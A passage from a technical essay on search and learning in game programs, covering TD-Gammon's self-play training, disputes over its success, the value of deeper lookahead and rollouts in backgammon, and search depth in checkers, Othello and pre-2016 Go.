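- α is the learning rate, a small constant that limits the size of each change. Tesauro used 0.1.
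- ∇*Y*ₖ is the gradient. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the output for position *k* would rise if that weight increased slightly.
- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much the program also corrects its estimates for earlier positions. At 0 it corrects only the latest estimate, and at 1 it corrects all of them equally. Tesauro used 0.7 in 1992. Later versions used 0, which worked about as well and halved the computation.

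Suppose a game has gone from position 2 to position 3, and the output for a White win has risen from 0.52 to 0.62. Take a single weight, whose gradient was 0.2 at position 1 and 0.1 at position 2. The weight changes by

0.1 × (0.62 − 0.52) × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.0024.

If the weight was 0.3000, it becomes 0.3024. The other weights change by the same rule, and together the changes move the estimate for position 2 slightly closer to 0.62 and also raise the estimate for position 1. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces *Y*ₜ₊₁. If White wins a plain game and the network had given that outcome a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1.

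TD updates, repeated over many games, partly replace search. A search improves a position's score by replacing it with scores from further along in the game, and must do so again at every move. TD learning also passes information about results back from later positions to earlier ones, but it stores that information in the weights, so the program can use it immediately during play. Tesauro drew the same contrast between other programs, which used their computing power for deep searches during the game, and TD-Gammon, which used it for training beforehand.

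The training used no search beyond the player's own move. Each correction came from the one roll that came up and the one play the network chose. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which also learned by playing itself, used search both to choose moves and to calculate the errors it learned from. Later versions of TD-Gammon searched deeper when they played people, but according to *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, this affected only the choice of moves, and the learning stayed the same.

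### Starting from random play

The network began with random weights and chose moves for both sides, so at first it played at random and games could last thousands of plies. Tesauro tried training one network on the whole game mainly to have a baseline for more sensible methods, and did not expect it to work. But within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed, and build points. It learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands of games. The 40-unit network trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

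Tesauro then tested the network over 10,000 games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program typical of commercial backgammon software. He estimated that a human beginner would win about 40% of games against Gammontool, a decent intermediate player 60% and an expert 75%. Training raised the network's win rate from about 1% to 66.2%. The trained network also split 10,000 games evenly with Neurogammon, which had the benefit of hand-made features.

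The experiment also included networks with the same inputs that learned from more than 15,000 of a human expert's choices. On a set of test positions, these networks picked the expert's play more often than the self-taught ones did, but they were weaker in games. The best of them won 59.4% against Gammontool and lost to the best self-taught network by 45% to 55%. Tesauro thought that a network imitating an expert steers into the complicated positions that experts like, and then cannot evaluate them. A network that learns from its own games gets practice in the positions that its own style produces.

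### Was it the learning rule or the game?

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair doubted that TD learning deserved most of the credit. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, they noted that it had not led to similar breakthroughs in other games. To test how much TD learning mattered, they replaced it with hill-climbing, about the simplest method available, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998).

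Their network had nearly the same inputs as Tesauro's and 20 hidden units, and all its weights started at zero. At each step, they copied the current champion and added small random changes to the copy's weights. The two networks then played two pairs of games. Both games in a pair used the same dice, with the order of play reversed, to even out the luck. If the copy won at least three of the four games, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the copy's. Later in the run, they required the copy to win five games out of six, and then seven out of eight.

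After 100,000 steps, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best network produced won about 45%. At first, only one of ten repeat runs with the same settings produced a competitive player. When the winning requirement was raised only after challengers had begun to succeed often enough, all ten did.

Pollack and Blair attributed TD-Gammon's success to backgammon itself and to self-play. In backgammon, the trailing side usually keeps a real chance until the two sides have passed each other. When Pollack and Blair had their final network play itself, each side's winning chances typically stayed between about 15% and 85% until that point. An early mistake therefore seldom decides the game, and the program can still learn from its later decisions. The dice also keep a self-taught player from repeating the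 same few games. Self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength. In a variant of the experiment, networks that trained against a fixed opponent, weak or strong, ended up worse than networks that trained against themselves.

Pollack and Blair believed their networks were about as good as Tesauro's from 1992, but nobody had tested the 1992 networks against Pubeval. Tesauro (1998) tested each of them over 10,000 games in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*.

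| Network | Hidden units | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 20 | 40–45% |
| TD learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| TD learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| TD learning | 40 | 60.2% |

With 20 hidden units, the gap was 11 to 16 percentage points. Tesauro converted this into roughly 400 to 550 rating points on an internet backgammon server, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a linear function of the board, which gives each checker on each point a fixed value regardless of the rest of the position. Pubeval is linear too, so a network that had learned anything more should have beaten it. When he repeated the experiment, his best network won 41%, and its weights were still so small when it stopped improving that the hidden units behaved almost like weighted sums of their inputs.

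This shows that the learning rule mattered a lot, and that Pollack and Blair were wrong to call their results substantially similar to Tesauro's. But their broader point holds, because a method as crude as hill-climbing would probably fail in most games of this complexity, yet it produced a reasonable backgammon player. Later evolutionary methods did better. *GP-Gammon* (2005) describes programs evolved without TD learning, the best of which won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval. The networks on both sides of the hill-climbing dispute chose their moves at one ply, so the dispute was about how they came to evaluate positions well, not how far they looked ahead.

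### Adding a second ply

For version 1.0, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the inputs and doubled the number of hidden units. The program still searched only one ply. Version 2.0 was the first to examine the opponent's replies, using a selective two-ply search:

1. The network scores every legal play, as before.
2. The program keeps only the best few, four or five on average.
3. It runs a two-ply expectimax search on these plays alone, with the network scoring the positions after the opponent's replies. In the average over the opponent's 21 rolls, each of the 6 doubles has a weight of 1/36, and each of the 15 other rolls has a weight of 2/36.
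4. It makes the play with the best average.

Keeping only five of the 20 plays cuts the second ply from about 8,400 evaluations to about 5 × 21 × 20 = 2,100. Like other forward pruning, this can miss a good play if the network ranks it too low in the first round. TD-Gammon versions 3.0 and 3.1 extended the selective search to three plies.

### Results against people

| Version | Year | Hidden units | Training games | Lookahead depth | Opponents | Result |
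|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1991 | 40 | 200,000 | 1 ply | Programs only | Level with Neurogammon |
| 1.0 | 1991 | 80 | 300,000 | 1 ply | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 1992 | 40 or 80 | 800,000 | 2 plies | Various top players | −7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1993 | 80 | 1.5 million | 2 plies | Robertie | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1995 | 80 | 1.5 million | 3 plies | Neil Kazaross | +6 points in 20 games |
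| 3.1 | 1998 | 160 | over 6 million | 3 plies | Davis | −8 points in 100 games |

Accounts of the versions differ in a few details. Sutton and Barto say version 0.0 trained on 300,000 games, but Tesauro's original paper gives 200,000 for the 40-unit network. Sutton and Barto's table lists 40 hidden units for version 2.0, where other accounts have 80. The table also lists 80 for version 3.0, but their text says both final versions had 160, which seems to be true only of 3.1.

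The samples are far too small to show steady progress toward the best human players, though the results look like it. Every game changes the score by at least one point, so between equal players the standard deviation is at least 1 point per game and √*n* points over *n* games, which is more than 6 points over 40 games. Gammons and the doubling cube increase it. If 40% of games are worth 1 point, 40% are worth 2 and 20% are worth 4, the standard deviation is about 2.3 points per game, or 14 points over 40 games and 23 over 100. On that assumption, every result in the table is within one standard deviation of zero, and detecting a difference of 0.05 points per game would take more than 8,000 games.

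One game decided TD-Gammon's 1998 match against Davis, who was then world champion. TD-Gammon offered a bad double in that game, lost a gammon and gave up 32 points. It was 24 points ahead over the other 99 games.

Expert analysis of the plays is more informative. According to Tesauro, Robertie estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class players. On the same scale, the best earlier commercial program lost 0.66 points, and most lost well over a point. He thought version 1.0 had a decent chance of winning a regional tournament. Version 1.0 reached this level at one ply and was already better than any earlier program. Robertie put version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans, and would have favored it in a long session because it never got tired.

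Rollouts of each decision also remove most of the luck. By this measure, in the 40 games between Robertie and version 2.1, TD-Gammon lost 0.163 points per game through its checker plays and 0.013 through its doubling decisions, while Robertie lost 0.188 and 0.081. TD-Gammon therefore played better by about 0.09 points per game, but that is less than 4 points over 40 games, and it finished a point behind. In the 1998 match, version 3.1 lost 0.050 points per game through its checker plays, while Davis lost 0.183. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro's later account of the program, concludes that without lookahead its positional judgment rivaled that of human experts, and that with shallow lookahead it surpassed even the best players.

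It is hard to tell from this record how much of the improvement after version 1.0 came from lookahead, because other things changed too. Version 2.0 had a second ply but also more than twice as much training, and version 3.1 had a larger network as well as a third ply. Tesauro and Galperin's measure, equity loss on fixed test positions, allows a cleaner comparison.

### Good judgment and weak calculation

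TD-Gammon was strongest in complicated middle-game positions, where players must weigh long-term advantages that are hard to calculate. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analyzed dozens of its games and rolled out all the difficult decisions. He told Tesauro that the program's positional judgment was far better than his own. He was especially impressed by its choices between bold and safe plays, which he considered the heart of backgammon, and called its judgment there "nothing short of phenomenal".

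Some of TD-Gammon's choices changed how experts played. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, which risks a hit to build a valuable point quickly. Moving one of the two rearmost checkers instead did better in TD-Gammon's rollouts. A few top players won tournaments with this play, and within a few years the old one had almost vanished, though it later returned for 2-1. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, made a play with a roll of 4-4 that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose a different play, which its rollout estimated to be better by nearly a tenth of a point. TD-Gammon played these rollouts itself, so they could share its misjudgments, but the tournament results for the opening play are independent evidence.

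TD-Gammon was weaker in what players call technical positions, where a person can work out the relevant probabilities. Woolsey mentioned bringing checkers home while the opponent holds an anchor (a point in the player's home board occupied by at least two of the opponent's checkers). The player has to get past the anchor without leaving a checker exposed, and can count which of the next rolls would force them to expose one. The web page *the neural net backgammon programs*, which draws on Woolsey's findings, adds pure races as another example. The network only estimates such probabilities, but its errors in these positions usually make little difference because the plausible plays are close in value.

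TD-Gammon was weak in races from the start. On a set of racing positions, the 1992 network that had learned the whole game chose the expert's play about 65% of the time, much less often than networks Tesauro had trained only on races. Races come near the end of the game, where the network's estimates are closest to a known result, but Tesauro concluded that the way the network represented a position mattered more than its distance from the end. BKG, by contrast, played races almost perfectly because it looked up the answers in tables, but it was much less reliable elsewhere.

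Doubling was another weak point. Tesauro trained the network without the doubling cube and later fed its estimates into a doubling formula from the 1970s. Errors in those estimates mattered less when choosing a play, because they were usually similar for similar plays and so had little effect on the ranking, but a doubling decision depends on the estimate itself. Woolsey found that in some types of position TD-Gammon underestimated its risk of losing a gammon, and so accepted doubles that it should have refused.

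Tesauro expected more lookahead to help with the technical errors. In 1995, the program could search two plies in real time, and he thought a third would eliminate many of its endgame mistakes. Expert backgammon writers already commonly analyzed three plies to explain the best play in certain kinds of endgame.

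## How much does deeper search add in backgammon?

Tesauro and Galperin ran TD-Gammon 2.1 through their 800 test positions at one ply and again at two. The network was the same both times, so any difference came from examining the opponent's replies. The program lost an average of 0.0120 points per decision at one ply and 0.00843 at two, about 30% less. Over a game of 25 decisions, the second ply saved about 0.09 points. That is a lot at this level, since Robertie had estimated the whole gap between version 1.0 and world-class players at 0.2 to 0.25 points.

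Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best humans would lose only 0.005 to 0.006 points per decision, so TD-Gammon fell short of them on this test even at two plies. This suggests that lookahead does matter in backgammon. Their estimate may overrate human play, though. In a rollout analysis of Robertie's 40 games against the same version, his checker plays lost slightly more points than the program's.

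### Rollouts as a substitute for depth

The same experiment tested using rollouts to choose moves during play. The program rolled out each candidate move and chose the one with the best average result. The fixed player used in the rollouts, called the base player, ranged from random choice to TD-Gammon itself, and included linear networks, which had no hidden units.

| Base player | Loss per decision without rollouts | Loss per decision with rollouts |
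|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Linear network, board only | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Linear network with hit-probability features | 0.0291 | 0.00749 |
| 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.00318 to 0.00433 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 (80 hidden units) | 0.0120 | 0.00181 to 0.00269 |

The better of these two linear networks lost 0.32 points a game to one-ply TD-Gammon without rollouts. With rollouts, it won by 0.04 points a game and matched two-ply TD-Gammon on the test positions. Rollouts alone could raise a program of at best intermediate strength to a strong expert level.

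One decision required the base player to choose about a million moves, even though the program dropped a candidate once it was very unlikely to be the best or too close to the leader for the choice to matter. The linear networks could do this in 5 to 10 seconds on 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer. The networks with hidden units were at least 100 times slower, so Tesauro and Galperin gave them truncated rollouts, which stopped after 11 steps for the smaller network and 7 for TD-Gammon. Stopping early also reduces the luck in each trial, so the program needs fewer trials. TD-Gammon took 18 seconds per move for the quicker version of these rollouts, which lost 0.00269, and 65 seconds for the more thorough one, which lost 0.00181.

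Both results beat the estimate for the best humans, but TD-Gammon 2.1 had also produced the grades, by rolling out every legal play at one ply. If it consistently misplays some type of position, its rollouts will misjudge that type too, and a player that uses the same network will get credit for the same mistake. Tesauro and Galperin suspected their best result for this reason. The result for the network with 10 hidden units is more reliable because a different network graded it, and it also beat the human estimate. But the smaller network had the same input features as TD-Gammon and learned in the same way, so the two may misjudge some of the same positions.

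### Pruning at the dice

Unlike a rollout, which samples the dice, a full search has to consider every roll. Hauk (2004) estimated in *Search in Trees with Chance Nodes* how long this would take with GNU Backgammon's network, which took about 0.05 milliseconds per position. Without pruning, a three-ply search would take about 3 minutes, a four-ply search 21 hours and a five-ply search roughly a year.

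Hauk tested Ballard's two pruning methods, Star1 and Star2, which nobody had yet tried on a real game. Star1 is the basic method. Suppose the program has already found a play worth α and is now examining another. It has searched some of the opponent's rolls, which have probabilities *P*₁ to *P*ᵢ, and found that they lead to values *V*₁ to *V*ᵢ for the player. If *U* is the highest possible score, the program can drop the play as soon as

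*P*₁*V*₁ + … + *P*ᵢ*V*ᵢ + (1 − *P*₁ − … − *P*ᵢ) × *U* ≤ α.

In backgammon this cutoff comes late, because *U* is far above ordinary scores. Suppose α = +0.10, *U* = +3 (the value of winning a backgammon), and every roll by the opponent leaves the player at −0.2. The play is clearly worse than α, but Star1 must count each unsearched roll as +3, so it can stop only after searching 33 of the 36 rolls.

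Star2 first probes each roll by examining just one of the opponent's replies. The opponent can choose that reply or a better one, so that reply's score is an upper limit on what the player can get after that roll. If these limits average +0.05 over all the rolls, the play cannot be worth more than +0.05. A program that has already found a better play can then drop this one after looking at about 21 positions instead of 420. When the probes don't rule out a play, they still give the full search tighter limits.

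The method depends on probing good replies. Hauk's program chose a reply that hit a checker if there was one, otherwise one that made a point, and otherwise the first on its list. With these crude rules, the probes succeeded about two-thirds of the time. The table gives averages over 500 positions in which the two sides could still hit each other.

| | Expectimax | Star1 | Star2 |
|---|---|---|---|
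| Positions examined at 2 plies | 12,287 | 11,372 | 3,544 |
| Positions examined at 3 plies | 6.5 million | 5.3 million | 0.53 million |
| Time at 3 plies | 315 seconds | 259 seconds | 21 seconds |

Hauk thought 21 seconds was probably still too slow for tournament play, but Hauk, Buro and Schaeffer (2004) reported in *\*-Minimax Performance in Backgammon* that Star2 let strong programs search full-width to depth 5 under tournament conditions, up from depth 3. These depths are levels of the tree, so the increase was from two plies to three.

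### When another ply hardly helps

The extra ply helped little. Hauk played copies of GNU Backgammon against each other at different search depths, without the doubling cube. In one set of matches, with 18,000 games per pairing, the copies used GNU's own search, which prunes heavily. In the others they used Star2, and in some of these Hauk added errors to the network's scores. The table shows the deeper copy's share of wins.

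| Pairing | GNU's own search | Star2 | Star2, errors up to 0.015 | Star2, errors up to 0.030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plies against 1 | 50.9% | 50.6% | 55.5% | 59.0% |
| 3 plies against 1 | 51.8% | 51.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| 3 plies against 2 | 51.6% | 52.5% | 51.6% | 53.4% |

The differences in the first column are too large to be luck, since the standard error over 18,000 games is only about 0.4 percentage points, but they are small, and Hauk called the three depths nearly identical. If every game counts one point, winning 50.9% of games is worth about 0.02 points a game, while the second ply gave TD-Gammon 2.1 about 0.09.

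GNU's training probably explains much of this. After the network learned from self-play, its developers collected positions in which it chose different plays at one ply and at three. They rolled out the best candidates and trained the network on the results, using more than 110,000 positions. The network therefore learned many of the corrections that a deeper search would have made. Playing at one ply, it reached a rating of about 1930 on the First Internet Backgammon Server, roughly expert level there.

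The matches with added errors show that search becomes valuable again when evaluation is worse. According to GNU Backgammon's *Predefined settings*, errors of up to 0.015 and 0.030 correspond to the program's "Advanced" and "Intermediate" levels, while its "Expert" level uses the unaltered network with no lookahead. But artificial errors may exaggerate the benefit of search, because they vary from one position to the next and partly cancel out when the program averages over 21 rolls. A real network tends to misjudge similar positions in the same way, and averaging does not remove a shared error.

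Another reason to expect deeper search to help, given in the blog post *multiple plies* (2012), is that a network should become more accurate closer to the end of the game. This is certainly true at the very end, but one or two extra plies in the middle of a game don't bring the end much closer.

### Training with a second ply

Search could also improve the training data, even if it adds little during play. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver tested this in backgammon in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (2000), using two methods they had developed for their chess program, KnightCap. They started from the weights of LGammon, a program by Mark Land that had learned through one-ply self-play, much as TD-Gammon had. LGammon was rated 1600 to 1680 on the First Internet Backgammon Server, where the average was about 1500.

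Two copies of LGammon each trained for another 50,000 games, now choosing their moves with a two-ply search. One copy learned from the positions that occurred in play, as in ordinary temporal-difference learning, and the other learned from the positions at the end of the search. In chess, the second method uses the final position of the line that the program rates best for both sides. Backgammon has no single such line because of the dice, so the program averaged over the opponent's possible rolls.

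After every 5,000 games, each copy played 1,600 games against the original weights, with both sides searching two plies. The results stayed roughly even and showed no consistent trend. Baxter and colleagues concluded that the best network for one-ply play is probably close to the best one for two-ply play.

This is good evidence that adding a second ply is not an easy way to improve training, but it doesn't show that LGammon's weights were as good as they could be. LGammon was rated well below GNU's later rating on the same server, so a better network was clearly possible. Continued training may also stay near its starting weights, and a network trained with two-ply search from the beginning might develop differently. With 1,600 games per match, an improvement of one or two percentage points would have been hard to detect. The experiment also didn't test whether two-ply play is better than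 one-ply play, because both sides always searched two plies. Baxter and colleagues wrote that three-ply search had significantly improved TD-Gammon's performance.

### Modern programs at three plies and beyond

Michael Depreli's comparisons best show how much further plies add to strong programs. Depreli had the programs analyze 500 games played for money, including the doubling decisions. Wherever the programs disagreed, volunteers rolled out the choices and added up the points each program lost through its mistakes. The 2012 comparison, which eXtreme Gammon's developers published on their website, required more than 5,000 rollouts. The table gives the total points lost, with all depths counted as in chess.

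| Lookahead depth | eXtreme Gammon 2 | GNU Backgammon 1.00 | BGBlitz 2.8 | Snowie 4 (2010 data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 plies | 16.2 | 21.0 | 37.5 | 45.0 |
| 4 plies | 11.9 | 16.8 | 32.5 | – |
| 5 plies | 9.0 | 12.5 | – | – |

A fourth ply reduced the losses by 13 to 26%, and a fifth reduced them by about another quarter. These reductions are not much smaller than the 30% that TD-Gammon gained from its second ply. But the programs' losses were already so small that even eXtreme Gammon's two extra plies saved only about 7 points over 500 games.

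Better evaluation helped more than deeper search. According to *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?*, the first version of eXtreme Gammon lost 31.2 points at three plies and 19.5 at five. The second version lost 16.3 at three plies, so the improvements between versions reduced the loss by more than two extra plies did.

These grades have the same weakness as Tesauro and Galperin's, because eXtreme Gammon 2 played the rollouts. In 2010, when GNU Backgammon played them, the first version of eXtreme Gammon still did better than GNU at three plies, losing 35.7 points to GNU's 42.4. The change of grader lowered that version's measured loss to 31.2, so some of the errors counted against it in 2010 were probably GNU's own. The positions also came from games between programs, and human games may lead to different ones.

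Searching a third ply can change which play looks best. In an example from eXtreme Gammon's developers, a player near the end of the game rolls 6-2 and can hit a checker. At two plies, hitting scores +0.309 and the best alternative +0.191. At three plies, hitting drops to +0.125 and the alternative rises to +0.225. A rollout confirmed that hitting was a mistake that loses 0.085 points. With the program's default settings, a three-ply search would still have made this mistake, because it examines a play at the third ply only if the play is within 0.080 points of the best one after the second, and the right play was 0.118 behind.

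An extra ply can also make a program worse at doubling. In Depreli's 2010 comparison, GNU's checker play improved when it searched four plies instead of three, but its losses from wrong doubles rose from 1.7 points to 10.3, and its total losses rose from 42.4 to 47.1. Hauk had already found that GNU's scores depended on whether the search depth was odd or even. Over 3,200 positions, its one-ply scores differed from its three-ply scores by an average of only 0.002 points, but from its two-ply scores by 0.028. Like TD-Gammon's misjudged equities, a shift like this harms doubling more than the choice of play. By version 1.00, GNU was losing only 1.8 points from wrong doubles at four plies.

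Depreli's tables start at three plies. Backgammon Galaxy, a site for playing online, measured what the earlier plies add by comparing the programs' equity estimates with deep rollouts. It used 1,721 positions in which its users had made serious mistakes. Measured against eXtreme Gammon's rollouts, the average errors in points were:

| Lookahead depth | eXtreme Gammon | GNU Backgammon |
|---|---|---|
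| 1 ply | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| 2 plies | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| 3 plies | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| 4 plies | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| 5 plies | – | 0.043 |

The second ply removed about a quarter of the error in both programs, but GNU's fifth ply removed only 5%. These figures measure the accuracy of the scores, not the quality of the moves. The rollouts are not exact, since eXtreme Gammon's and GNU's differed by an average of 0.017 points.

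Beyond three or four plies, truncated rollouts are usually a better use of time than a wider search, as Tesauro and Galperin's results had suggested. eXtreme Gammon offers several kinds, including XGR+, which in the first version played 360 games of seven plies each and used a statistical correction to reduce the effect of lucky rolls. In the 2012 comparison, the second version lost 6.5 points with XGR+ and 9.0 with a five-ply search. XGR+ was also faster than Snowie at three plies, which lost 45.0. A stronger setting, XGR++, lost 4.1.

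### Learned search and programs without search

Monte Carlo tree search has also worked in backgammon. MuZero, a program from DeepMind, learns a model of a game from experience and searches with that model instead of the rules. The original MuZero could learn only deterministic models, which cannot represent dice. In 2022, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* introduced Stochastic MuZero, which can represent chance events. With a much smaller search budget, it outplayed GNU Backgammon's "Grandmaster" setting, which searches four plies. That result doesn't show how much the search contributed, because the two programs also had different networks. But search did contribute, because Stochastic MuZero played better when it ran more simulations per move.

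Some developers are again trying to do without search. *PureTD* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to money games and uses no search when the program plays. Others use search to train a network, as GNU's developers did. *PureTD* describes one such program, Backgammon-NN, which its developer, Whittington, released in July 2026. Whittington's earlier networks learned by self-play but stopped improving, so the current one learns from 22.5 million positions that GNU scored with a three-ply search.

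HedgeHog, another recent program, uses the same type of fast network as Stockfish. Hauk suggested in 2004 that faster evaluation might make deeper search worthwhile in backgammon. GNU's network then scored about 21,000 positions a second, and Hauk thought that a program scoring about a million could search four full plies.

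## How deep do programs search in checkers, Othello, Go and Stratego?

Chess and backgammon alone can't show whether world-class play usually needs deep search. Programs have also challenged the best humans at checkers, Othello, Go and Stratego, ranging from no search to about 20 plies.

### Checkers

Checkers, or draughts on an 8 × 8 board, suits deep search even better than chess. Captures are compulsory, so a player has only about three legal moves on average, and about eight when there is nothing to capture. A group at the University of Alberta began work on the program Chinook in 1989. In August 1992 Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost five games in 42 years. Tinsley won by four games to two, with 33 draws.

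Chinook searched to an average minimum depth of 19 plies in that match. Schaeffer, who led the project, explains in *Man Versus Machine*, his account of the match, that a 20-ply search covered every move to at least 20 plies and could follow interesting lines for 40 or more. The 19-ply figure is therefore nominal, like Deep Blue's 12.

Endgame databases extended the search further. Chinook's databases stored the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, and for about 40% of the 111 billion positions with four pieces on each side. When a line reached one of these positions, the program could use the known result instead of an estimate. In the first game, Chinook rated the position even until its search reached 17 plies and found a big advantage for Tinsley. Later in the game, it searched 21 plies ahead and found a way into a drawn endgame that the team had only just added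 to the database.

A deeper search would have saved Chinook in the fifth game. It played a losing move that it had evaluated as a draw, and with a few more minutes it would have found the move that did draw. Schaeffer thought a computer twice as fast would have been enough. But Chinook had also gotten into trouble because it did not account for how vulnerable a lone checker is to a king attacking from behind. The same gap gave Tinsley a winning position in the seventh game, though he missed the win.

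After the match, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) argued in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that searching deeper eventually improves play too little to justify the extra computation, and that checkers programs were close to that point. They called their evidence anecdotal, but matches between copies of a program support their argument. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that extra plies brought decreasing benefits in checkers and Othello, whereas a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring about 80%. Chess may have differed only because its programs had not yet searched deeply enough, since Heinz later found decreasing benefits there too.

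ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers* says that Chinook played better at 19 plies than at 21 or 23. That would be surprising, because a program normally plays at least as well when it searches deeper with the same evaluation function. The Chinook team's statement, which ChessBase quotes, mentions only diminishing returns from deeper search.

For the 1994 rematch, Chinook had twice as many processors, each five times as fast, which added at least two plies to its search. The developers expected little from this and worked mainly on knowledge. Chinook's evaluation function added up about two dozen features with hand-tuned weights. The developers found that a single tactic, in which a player gives up one checker to capture two, caused about half of the program's serious misjudgments. They built a table of eight million patterns that flagged positions where the tactic might be available, so that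 the program could search further. The table and a few other additions removed about three-quarters of the major errors.

The first six games of the rematch were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health and died the following year, so the match never showed who was stronger. Schaeffer's group later proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play, and *Checkers Is Solved* describes a strategy that never loses. Frequent draws are therefore a likely reason for the falling returns from deeper search, as in chess.

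### Othello

Othello players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, turning over any opposing discs they trap between two of their own. The player with more discs at the end wins. An average position has about ten legal moves. In August 1997, three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games to none. Logistello ran on an ordinary PC and searched about 160,000 positions a second, roughly one eight-hundredth of Deep Blue's speed.

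Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, does not say how deep the Othello program Logistello searched in the match, but the depth can be estimated from the program's speed. Logistello could examine 9.6 million positions in a minute. With ten moves per position and near-ideal pruning, it could search every line to about 12 plies in that time. Its selective search looked five to seven plies further in some lines, for a total of 17 to 19 plies. Near the end of a game, programs could search to the final position. By 2000, the fastest could work out the winner within minutes when about 26 moves remained.

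The selective search used a method called ProbCut. It relies on the fact that a shallow search usually gives a similar score to a deep one:

1. Before the program is used, the programmer searches many positions to both 4 and 8 plies. From these he fits a formula that predicts the deep score from the shallow one, and measures the typical error, σ.
2. During play, the program searches a position to 4 plies and predicts the 8-ply score.
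3. If the prediction is at least 1.5σ outside the range of scores that could affect the choice of move, the program skips the deep search.

If the program already has a move worth +2 discs and σ is 4 discs, it can drop an alternative whose predicted score is −4 or lower. If the errors are normally distributed, it wrongly drops a better move at most about 7% of the time. This version scored 74% against full-width search over 70 games. An improved version, which made such checks at several depths, played as well as full-width search in a twenty-fifth of the time.

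Logistello also learned its evaluation function. Buro chose patterns of squares, such as edges, diagonals and corner regions. Each square is empty, black or white, so a 3 × 3 corner can be filled in 3^9 = 19,683 ways, and the program stores a weight for each. To score a position, it adds 46 of these weights and one more for whether the number of empty squares is odd or even. It has separate weights for 13 stages of the game.

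Logistello learned its weights, about 1.2 million in all, from several million positions generated by self-play and labelled with their true or approximate minimax values. Training chose the weights that minimized the total squared error, Σ(*rᵢ* − *e*(*pᵢ*))², where *rᵢ* is the label of position *pᵢ* and *e*(*pᵢ*) is the program's score for it. Unlike TD-Gammon's network, the finished function needs only table lookups and additions, so it is fast enough for deep search.

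Buro compared this function with Logistello's previous one in 140-game matches. The table shows the percentage scored by the previous version.

| Depth of the new version | Previous version at the same depth | Previous version one ply deeper | Previous version two plies deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 59 | 83 |
| 3 | 32 | 46 | 70 |
| 5 | 34 | 50 | 61 |
| 7 | 26 | 44 | 48 |
| 9 | 32 | 38 | 54 |

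At depth 1, one extra ply more than made up for the weaker evaluation function, but at depths 7 and 9 the program with the weaker function needed about two. Better knowledge was therefore worth more plies in deeper searches, as with HiTech and LoTech in chess.

The table also shows that two extra plies raised the previous version's score from 34% to 83% at depth 1, a gain of about 390 Elo points, but only from 32% to 54% at depth 9, a gain of about 160. Each percentage has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the gains are rough. Still, the gain at depth 9, about 80 Elo points per ply, is close to what Fritz 6 gained in chess at depths 10 and 11, so the returns from extra depth seem to fall in Othello much as they do in chess.

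Search depth alone had not been enough to beat the best humans. Bill, the leading Othello program of the late 1980s, searched 8 or 9 plies in five-minute games on a PC like Logistello's, but was only about as strong as Logistello searching 3 plies.

### Go before 2016

Go players place stones on a 19 × 19 board and have about 250 legal moves in an average position. At Deep Blue's speed, an ideally pruned search could finish eight plies in three minutes, examining about 7.8 billion positions (2 × 250^4). A ninth ply would raise the total to about 980 billion. At Logistello's speed, the same search would finish only five plies in three minutes.

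Even these figures hold only if a Go program can score a position as quickly as a chess program. Counting material gives a reasonable first estimate in chess but is of little use in Go, where the result depends on which groups of stones will survive. Determining whether one group will survive may itself take a long search. Buro noted in 2000 that amateurs could still easily beat the best programs, because full-width search was infeasible and no good evaluation function was available.

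Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted from 2006, got around both problems. It scored positions by rollouts with random or nearly random moves, so it needed no evaluation function, and it concentrated on promising moves instead of searching all 250 equally. A common rule is to try the move with the highest value of

*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *w* is the number of wins that followed, *N* is the number of simulations through the current position, and *c* controls how much the program explores. Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 1. A move with 36 wins in 60 tries gets 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88, and one with 5 wins in 10 tries gets 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. The program tries the second move next, because 10 games are too few to rule it out.

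The new programs improved quickly. In 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, placing nine stones before its opponent's first move. By 2013 Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten well-known professionals with four-stone handicaps. These programs had reached strong amateur level but were still much weaker than the best humans. One persistent weakness was fights where only one reply works at each turn, because random play rarely finds the whole sequence. No program beat a top professional in an even match until 2016, when AlphaGo did so by combining tree search with trained networks.

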